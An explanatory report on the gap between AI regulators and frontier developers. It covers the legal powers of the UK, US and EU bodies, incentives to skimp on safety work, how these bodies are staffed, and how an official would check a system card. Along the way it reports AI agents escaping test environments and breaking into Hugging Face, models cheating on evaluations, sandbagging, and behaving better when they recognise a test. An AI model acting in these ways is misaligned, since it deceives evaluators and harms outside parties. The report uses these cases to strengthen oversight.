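# The technical expertise gap between AI regulators and frontier developers

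## What is the expertise gap, and why does it matter?

The technical expertise gap is the difference between what a government body must understand to check an AI developer's safety claims and what its own staff can understand without the developer's help. A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also do much of the research into whether their own models are safe. Governments have begun to set up bodies that test the models or examine that research. Britain opened one in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in 10 other countries.

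Independence from the developer matters because an official who asks a company to explain a test result may get a clear answer, learn a great deal from it, and still be unable to tell whether it is right. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes the same dependence among US lawmakers, who need enough technical literacy to know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. When they lack it, they rely on company-sponsored briefings, and many of the people who could correct those briefings already work for the companies. A testing body needs far deeper knowledge than a congressional office does, because it has to inspect models rather than write laws.

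The gap is also relative. Even if a government's staff remains as skilled as before, the gap can widen because models have become harder to test, or narrow if developers publish evidence that is easier to check.

Much of what a regulator would check falls under alignment work, the research and engineering that aims to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend and to find out whether it does. The usual tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers report the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release.

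One example of an evaluation is DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre and published in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it consists of 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They were right about half the time, and the best about two-thirds of the time. They usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous.

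Those numbers need interpretation. A reader has to ask whether a model that scores 67% would really help a novice who wants to make something harmful, and whether it had seen similar questions in training. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the test questions had to be ones no model had ever seen, since models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they do well on the test without having the ability it is supposed to measure. A reader of a system card has to ask such things about every result in it, and the company whose product is at stake has usually chosen the tests.

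### What the three bodies may legally do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government research body with no regulatory powers. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that it cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. In September 2026, AISI wrote in a letter that Anthropic had said nobody outside the US could use its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. There were also reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, though Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states as fact that the Trump administration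 had blocked testers outside the US. On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that testing of the latest models had resumed. That month the government also proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, still listed a "lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps.

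CAISI, the American counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its testing also depends on consent. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it had not been published. CAISI and two security agencies also issued guidance with 10 practices for cases in which AI agents undermine their operators' controls during training or testing. These practices are voluntary too, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Congress might impose binding duties. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,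 Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the sponsor of one bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still reworking it to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of these bodies that can compel developers. The EU AI Act has placed duties on providers of new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor). Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's powers. It can demand documents and information under Article 91, and under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. Article 93 lets it require a provider to reduce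 a risk or, at the extreme, withdraw the model from the market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", but it soon went further, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

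### Why unverifiable effort tends to disappear

If an overseer has rules to apply but its staff cannot judge the work those rules require, the worry about the expertise gap rests on an argument about incentives.

1. A government requires developers to make a serious effort at safety.
2. Serious effort costs money, researchers' time and computing power, and sometimes it delays a release.
3. The overseer sees a report of the effort. If its staff cannot tell careful work from work that merely looks careful, both reports get the same reception.
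4. The developer that did the careful work has paid more and got nothing for it from the overseer.
5. Its competitors have a reason to supply the cheaper kind, and then so does the careful developer, which has to compete with them.

The used car market has the same problem. When buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one, they will not pay extra for the good one, so owners of good cars stop selling them.

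A little algebra shows what expertise contributes. Let *C* be the extra cost of doing the work properly, and *F* what a developer loses if the overseer rejects its work. Let *d* be the overseer's power of discrimination: the chance that it rejects poor work minus the chance that it rejects good work. A developer that cares only about cost and penalties will do the work properly when

*d* × *F* > *C*.

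If the staff cannot tell the difference, *d* is zero and no fine is large enough to matter. If the overseer cannot impose a penalty or withhold approval, *F* is close to zero, and even brilliant staff do not change the calculation, at least by this route.

When *F* is large, even a modest *d* creates a strong incentive to do safety work. Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. At that level, each percentage point of discrimination would justify about €90 million of safety work. This assumes that the Commission would impose the maximum fine, which its record with the Digital Services Act, a similar law for large online platforms, gives some reason to doubt. It opened proceedings against X, TikTok, Meta and others, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

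The argument assumes that developers answer only to the overseer and their rivals. Companies also worry about lawsuits and customers, and some of their staff worry about the danger itself. Some alignment work also has commercial value, because a model that does what its users ask is a better product. The incentive to skimp should therefore be strongest for work with little commercial return, such as looking for rare and severe failures.

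It also assumes that nothing simpler can replace judgement. An overseer could count inputs, such as the number of safety researchers or the hours spent on testing, but developers can easily inflate these numbers.

The most disputable assumption is that nobody outside government can do the checking. If independent evaluators or academics could tell good work from poor and were free to report what they found, officials could rely on their verdict much as a financial regulator relies on auditors. The AI Act already obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But somebody still has to know which evaluators to trust, and Christoph thinks the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller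 than the AI Office's own small unit.

Regulators also learn of some failures from the press. On 6 November 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments. In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Press coverage can therefore reveal failures that official reporting misses, but only after they have happened and somebody has noticed them. Regulators can't use it to tell a careful developer from a careless one that has been lucky.

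All of this describes an incentive, which is weaker than evidence that any particular company has cut back its safety work because officials could not judge it. The case for closing the gap does not depend on such evidence. A web summary of the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that society must not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same applies to safety claims, which an overseer who cannot assess the evidence has to take on faith.

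### People, access and power

Complaints that governments cannot keep up with AI tend to conflate three shortages: people who can judge developers' work, access to developers' models and internal data, and legal power to demand things and penalise refusal. Changes to salaries and hiring rules address the first, agreements or statutes the second, and legislation the third, so a government can spend plenty of money on the wrong remedy. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats them separately, with headings for statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, and a "power to stop".

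In September 2026, Britain lacked access to Mythos 5.1. AISI's scientists were as able as they had been in the summer, and hiring more of them would not have restored access. It came back through conversations with the US government, and Narayan said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be clear-eyed about how permanent any such outcome is. His plans that month did not promise a legal remedy either, according to Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. She told ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that they contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers.

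The AI Office has the opposite problem. It has strong powers but, on Christoph's account, far too few people for its mandate. The scope of those powers is also uncertain. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the AI Act covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Office will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the courts prefer the narrower reading, better engineers at the Office will not help with such incidents.

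Another worry at CAISI is whether its experts can share their findings, because skilled staff close the expertise gap for the public only if they can do so. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, the fuller version in Independent en Español, adds that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that critics fear its findings could be altered or suppressed in deference to industry.

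The shortages affect one another. An official who has a legal right to documents but doesn't know which ones matter will ask for the wrong ones. Good staff can also win access that no law guarantees. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI's testing has found dozens of vulnerabilities, which presumably gives developers some reason to keep giving it access. People disagree about which shortage is the biggest constraint.

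### Where new AI PhDs go

The best statistics on the supply of people concern new PhDs. In 2024, just under 2% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into government, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Its chart shows 288 going to industry and 145 to academia, which leaves nine for government. These figures cover only departments that answered a survey, so the true numbers are higher, but the proportions look sound. The proportions in two broader counts, of computing doctorates in general, are similar. One is *Doctoral Programs*, from the Computing Research Association (CRA), which also runs the survey behind the Stanford figures. The other is the US government's tally in NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients*.

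| Source | Whom it counts | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | New AI PhDs, US and Canada, 2024 | 62.75% | 31.59% | 1.96% |
| CRA | US computing PhDs with known outcomes, 2024–25 | 61.7% | 32.2% | 2.9% |
| NCSES | US computer and information science PhDs with definite jobs, 2024 | 63.0% | 30.3% | 2.4% |

Industry's share of new AI PhDs fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024, excluding graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in other situations. The number going to industry hardly changed (280 in 2022 and 288 in 2024), while the number taking academic jobs nearly doubled. Government's share has risen slightly from a low of 0.7% in 2021. These shifts may not last. Across computing as a whole, in the departments that CRA follows from year to year, industry's share fell to 54.8% in 2024 but recovered to 61.4% in 2025.

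These are first jobs, and "industry" includes banks and chip makers as well as frontier developers. "Government" is just as broad, so only some of the nine can have gone into work related to AI oversight. A testing body needs a modest number of people who have already done this kind of work, not a large share of each year's graduates. Since most new PhDs start in industry, it will often have to hire those experienced people from there.

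## What must an official be able to judge?

A recent case shows why a government would want officials with technical expertise. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released a model called Claude Opus 5.5 and its *System Card* (2026). For anyone who oversees alignment work, the most important sentence in the card's summary is the company's overall assessment that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". Misalignment means that a model pursues something its developer did not intend.

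An official who has to accept or dispute that sentence must answer six questions. A careful reader can answer some of them from the published documents alone, but the others require access to the model itself.

| Question | Skill it needs | Are documents enough? |
|---|---|---|
| What does the developer claim? | Close reading of technical language | Yes |
| Which tests bear on the claim? | Knowledge of evaluation methods and of how AI systems fail | Mostly |
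| Did the tests draw out the model's real behaviour? | Machine-learning engineering, practice in provoking failures | No, the reviewer has to run the model |
| Could the model tell it was under test? | Experimental design, methods for reading a model's internal activity | Only in part; a full answer needs access to the internals |
| What did the developer leave out? | Knowledge of what a full assessment contains | Only in part; unredacted reports help |
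| Does the conclusion follow? | Statistics and argument | Yes, if the developer gives its numbers |

### What the claim is and what supports it

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the alignment risk from the company's most capable general-access model as "very low". By 1 September, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one incident of that kind, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of an AISI test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. A reviewer would want to know what separates "very low" from "low", and what finding would raise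 the rating again.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the argument behind the rating and makes eight claims about misalignment. The third and most ambitious is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour and is unknown to Anthropic. The report supports this claim with Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the particular way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. A reviewer who understands only tests can therefore check only the last of these four supports.

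The report also mainly covers Mythos 5 and a system Anthropic calls Model 2. Opus 5.5 came out the following month, so the reviewer has to decide whether the August reasoning applies to it. In November, Anthropic presented its next alignment argument, for Mythos 5.2, as a list of changes from the previous one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi likes this format but fears that people could accept one small change after another until the original argument no longer holds.

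Then the reviewer has to match tests to the claim. Anthropic's main alignment test is an automated audit that puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model got the best score so far. The company had also broadened its alignment testing to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, "though it still has limits". Some other results in the system card have little to do with the claim, even though they sound relevant. For example, when Anthropic tested the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards it applies in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison. That is worrying, but the claim is about the model's own conduct, not about people misusing it.

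Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports a more relevant result, that Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. This relative figure doesn't show how often the attempts occurred, because a fall from 20% of runs to 3% and a fall from 0.2% to 0.03% are both 85% reductions. An official should ask for the actual rates.

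### Whether the tests drew out real behaviour

A test can miss bad behaviour if it lacks the circumstances that trigger it. Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated this in August 2026 by training a version of Claude, which they nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find. The essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model learned to cheat on graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary Opus on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. A reviewer who had seen only those tests would have passed it. But when the researchers told the model that they would grade its response, and made a grader visible to it, they could get it to do such things.

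The length of a test matters too. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company let some staff use a model trained for long-running tasks, then paused access because of failures its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI concluded that an evaluation is most useful when its tasks resemble real use in kind and length.

Models may also hide what they can do. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes the concern in Anthropic's Risk Report about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, perhaps on someone's instructions or to reduce the monitoring it will face. To look for any of this, a reviewer has to run the model, vary the prompts and tools, and know from practice which variations tend to expose hidden behavior. A document can usefully show how hard the developer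 looked, but it can't replace this testing.

### Whether the model knew

A model can detect that it is being tested without mentioning it, so reading its written reasoning is not enough. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this problem. One network turns the numbers inside a model into text, and a second network tries to rebuild the numbers from that text. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the text has to carry information about the model's internal state. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output. Using the tool requires access to the model's internals, which ordinary customers do not have.

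Readings of this general kind connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made in 36% of the audit transcripts for Opus 5.5, 32% for Opus 5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, highlights these figures and points out that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Estimating the effect requires an experiment, although reading the documents was enough to notice that the estimate was missing.

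*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task on which models were known to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative and thinks Fable 5.2 may be the first model to react this way, so the result is not evidence against Opus 5.5. It does mean that a reviewer can't assume last year's answer, or even last month's, still holds.

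### What was missing, and whether the conclusion follows

Anthropic's announcement mentions that outside evaluators tested Opus 5.5 before release. One was METR, a nonprofit research group that measures what AI models can do. METR's work does not independently support the "low" rating, though readers could easily assume it does. In its summary, METR (2026) said it had examined whether the model would speed up AI research at Anthropic and had not tried to assess the model's alignment. METR had 10 business days of access for its capability tests, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. All of this is public, but readers have to think to look for it.

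Other omissions are harder to see from outside. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it worked from an unredacted copy, and an official would want the same. Knowing what a developer could have disclosed also helps an official notice what is missing. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists items that companies could share before a training run begins, such as the computing power they expect to use, a description of the training data, and their plans for monitoring risks during training.

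An official must also be able to judge whether a conclusion follows from its evidence, as the case of Mythos 5.2 shows. Anthropic wrote in the system card that its use of the model did not double the pace of its AI research. As the blogger thezvi pointed out, METR had estimated the acceleration at Anthropic only days before as 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of its 100 repeated fits came out at 2 or higher. METR's estimate was for a related internal model, not Mythos 5.2, but figures like these cannot support a confident claim that the acceleration was below 2. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold after all, because of what it expected from future models and not because of what it had observed. Thezvi also asked what result would have changed the company's mind. An official could ask any developer the same question,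 and none of this analysis required access to the model.

### One model, three measurements

Anyone who reviews numbers from an evaluation also has to know how the tester produced them. In June 2026 METR measured the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

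GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallowed. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) published the results under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
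|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | far outside the tasks' reliable range |

The interval in the first row covers only chance variation under one scoring rule. It does not account for the choice of rule, and the other two estimates both lie outside it. An official who received only that row might accept the interval as an adequate statement of uncertainty, even if they knew some statistics.

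Each rule also relies on a guess about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may not be true. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equivalent to working it out. Discarding the run also affects the result, because it left METR with no data on several long tasks, which are needed to distinguish a horizon of ten hours from one of a hundred. The upper limit on the horizon was therefore an absurd 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

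All three figures also depend on METR having caught the cheating, because any it missed counted as a success whichever rule it used. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale on which someone weighs 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. METR sensibly considered none of the numbers robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

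METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because a model that misbehaves openly, at a company that detects and reports the incidents, would probably show worse tendencies openly too. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. Opus 5.5's record audit score is similarly hard to interpret, because either better behaviour or a better ability to recognise an audit would produce it.

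### No failures in 300 trials

The second example needs only a little arithmetic. A developer reports that its model did nothing dangerous in 300 independent trials. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

If a model fails 1% of the time, the probability that it completes 300 trials without failing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. It would fail at least once in about 95% of such tests, so a reviewer who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. For any test with no failures, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

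That 1% bound still permits up to 10,000 failures in a million uses, which is too many if a single failure could be catastrophic. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred slight variations on one scenario provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials. The formula bounds the failure rate under test conditions, and that bound applies to real use only if the failure rate is the same there.

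If the model recognises 36% of the trials as tests, the figure from Opus 5.5's audit, and behaves well in those only because it recognises them, then just 192 trials carry any information and the bound rises to about 1.5%. This correction is small, but it assumes that the model recognises tests at random. If it recognises precisely the scenarios in which it would otherwise do harm, the trials give no bound, however many are run.

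The bound can also fail when the system runs for longer than the trials did. One customer left Opus 5.5 to work unattended for more than 18 hours, according to Help Net Security. If the 300 trials lasted an hour each, and the risk stays constant from hour to hour, a failure rate of 1% per hour gives a chance of about one in six that something goes wrong during an 18-hour run. Judging whether the trials resembled the actual use takes a specialist, though an undergraduate could do the arithmetic.

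### Approving a training run

Developers usually make such claims when they release a model, but OpenAI has proposed that they make them sooner. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea before deployment, asking developers to explain why a system was safe enough to develop.

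Nearly every item in the guidelines listed in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* would give a reviewer something difficult to judge. Under the guidelines, developers should track how often a model recognises tests, and stop if it passes a set threshold. A reviewer would have to decide whether 36% or 43% is acceptable, and whether the measurement would detect a model that conceals its awareness. Developers should also run a live monitor with high recall, one that catches a large share of misaligned actions. But recall can only be measured against known kinds of failure, so the figure leaves out any that nobody has thought of.

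Another guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model that loses reward for its stated intentions may learn to stop stating them. An official who doesn't know the field might think this guideline is backwards, since they would expect a grader that sees more to grade better. Some items are easier to judge. For example, a competent security engineer could check whether a company keeps its agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter.

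OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi) says the proposal might not be enough but would be far ahead of current practice. Internal review does sometimes stop a release. That same week, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions.

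Governments do not yet have a settled role in these arrangements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November, and the reviewers it mentions are OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company's leaders have also proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a capability threshold. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds, which would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published its own models' scores to help establish a common measure. Outsiders cannot verify these scores because they come from the company's internal code, so an official who had to use them to approve a crossing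 would be relying on a number that only the applicant could calculate. OpenAI's chief scientist also concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

### What only developers know

Most of the knowledge these reviews require is published. Textbooks cover statistics, and papers and blog posts describe evaluation methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions of their tool for popular open models, so an official could practise with the tool without any developer's permission.

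Some of the knowledge an official needs isn't in print, because people acquire it by training frontier models. They learn how often training tasks are broken, which oddities in a run are routine, and whether a fix has removed a bad behaviour or only stopped it from appearing in tests. Three of the four supports for the central claim in Anthropic's Risk Report rest on this kind of experience. An outsider can check that the reasoning is coherent, but would struggle to tell whether the experience behind it is typical or selectively reported. METR faced a version of this problem when it judged an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be low-risk partly because there were no "risk-critical changes" to its architecture or training incentives. To make that judgement, a reviewer has to learn what changed and know which changes are dangerous.

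There seems to be no study that compares reviewers who have trained frontier models with reviewers who haven't, so we have to judge from individual cases how much this inside knowledge matters, and the evidence is mixed. The criticisms of the Mythos 5.2 system card came from close reading, and peralice's experiment took a couple of days and one added sentence. Inside experience has also been a poor guide to new kinds of failure. OpenAI's own tests missed what its long-running model would do, and Anthropic became less sure of its safety rating after incidents it had not foreseen. But the Hacker Opus experiment was possible only because the researchers had the flawed training tasks and knew they were flawed.

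These cases suggest that a reviewing body needs a few people with frontier training experience, along with a larger number of good statisticians, engineers and security specialists. Without people with that experience, it could still catch a weak inference or a missing test, but it would have to rely on the developer's account of how training went, which a growing part of the argument depends on. It would also need to keep replacing them, because training methods change quickly and someone who left a frontier developer two years ago has never worked on a model like the ones now under review.

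## How is the UK AI Security Institute staffed?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. It began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government launched in June 2023 to build a research team inside government. The Taskforce had 14 researchers, according to a 2023 ministerial answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament. By June 2026, AISI had more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page.

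### Why the published headcounts differ

Published figures for AISI's size range from about 30 to about 250, mainly because they count different groups of people at different times.

In August 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The other 160 or so would include the policy, operations and strategy teams. That is the highest figure for AISI's technical staff. The lowest, "over 30 technical staff", was still on a page of the AISI website in March 2026, but it is out of date and matches the progress report AISI published in May 2024.

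A New York Times report of May 2026, which The Indian Express republished, said AISI had "roughly 100 employees." That figure probably covers only technical staff, since it agrees with AISI's own count of them a month later. If it covered the whole staff, AISI would have lost 150 people in nine months. Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announces the hiring of an AISI strategist, instead says that AISI grew from dozens of staff to hundreds during her two years there.

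| Date | Figure | Whom it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14 | Taskforce researchers | Parallel Parliament |
| May 2024 | over 30 | Technical staff | AI Security Institute |
| August 2025 | about 250 | All staff | Transformer |
| August 2025 | about 90 | Technical staff | Transformer |
| May 2026 | roughly 100 | "Employees", probably technical staff | The Indian Express |
| June 2026 | over 100 | Technical staff | AI Security Institute |

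An older figure of roughly 200 officials can also mislead because it combines AISI with the government's entire AI Policy Directorate. It comes from a ministerial answer of February 2024, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The technical team therefore roughly tripled in the 15 months to August 2025. Growth seems to have slowed since then, although "over 100" is only a minimum and AISI does not appear to have published a total headcount since that month. In November 2026, AISI's *Careers* page listed no open technical roles, although AISI was advertising for an engineer to run its workplace technology. AISI did not explain this on the page, but the team may have reached its planned size, or AISI may have paused hiring while the government reorganised the departments around it.

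### Budget

AISI had £66 million per financial year as of June 2026. It started with £100 million, according to Transformer, and in May 2026 the New York Times reported total government backing of £360 million. That total equals almost five and a half years of funding at £66 million a year, and AISI was then less than three years old, so it probably includes money for future years, though the newspaper didn't specify the period.

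An independent comparison gives a similar annual figure. The Associated Press reported on 30 November 2026 that the American centre receives about $10 million a year, around one-eighth of AISI's budget (*UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, WSOC-TV). That implies about $80 million for AISI, or £60 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used.

AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. This sum is the cost of national programmes that other researchers also use, so it is not part of AISI's budget.

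### A start-up inside government

Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, told Transformer that the government had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could act like a start-up. For example, AISI gives applicants for technical jobs coding tests or technical interviews, and does not require other applicants to answer in the rigid formats common in the civil service. It can also pay technical staff more than ordinary civil servants and recruit from almost any country.

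Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that bureaucratic friction fell over time because AISI used its freedom to get results, and people in government then allowed it more.

In the summer of 2026, Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), to which AISI belonged. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI would join the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. This brings AISI closer to the prime minister, but Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, warned that such changes take 12 months, long enough for three generations of frontier models.

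AISI says its research areas include cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Safeguards are defences that stop people from misusing a model. Control means keeping a model in check even if it is somewhat misaligned, for instance by having a second system monitor it. Autonomy covers whether a model can, for example, copy itself or do AI research without help. Some teams work across these areas. The red team, for example, attacks models' safeguards and tests how models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them.

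Many senior staff came from the companies whose models they test. Irving had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer until September 2026, had led OpenAI's governance team. Other leaders came from the University of Oxford and the intelligence services. Some junior staff turned down industry jobs. Xander Davies, who led a red team at 25, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco.

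### Turnover at the top

AISI's leadership changed almost completely between the summer of 2025 and the autumn of 2026. Its founding director, Ollie Ilott, became the senior official for AI at DSIT in August 2025. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him on an interim basis, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete became AISI's third director in about a year. The same month, the government chose Ilott to lead a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). This Taskforce is separate from the one that became AISI.

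De Zoete is a former government adviser who helped to establish AISI and founded a technology company. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Nate Burnikell, who had spent a decade in government departments, joined him as chief strategy officer. UKTN's account of their careers mentions no AI research, so AISI depends on other senior staff for technical judgement. Two of the most prominent of those staff left in 2026.

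Leung left her full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says that she will remain involved as vice-chair and as security adviser to the new Taskforce, and will hold a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. In the announcement, the Cabinet Office promised a new AI adviser to the prime minister but did not mention a successor as chief technology officer.

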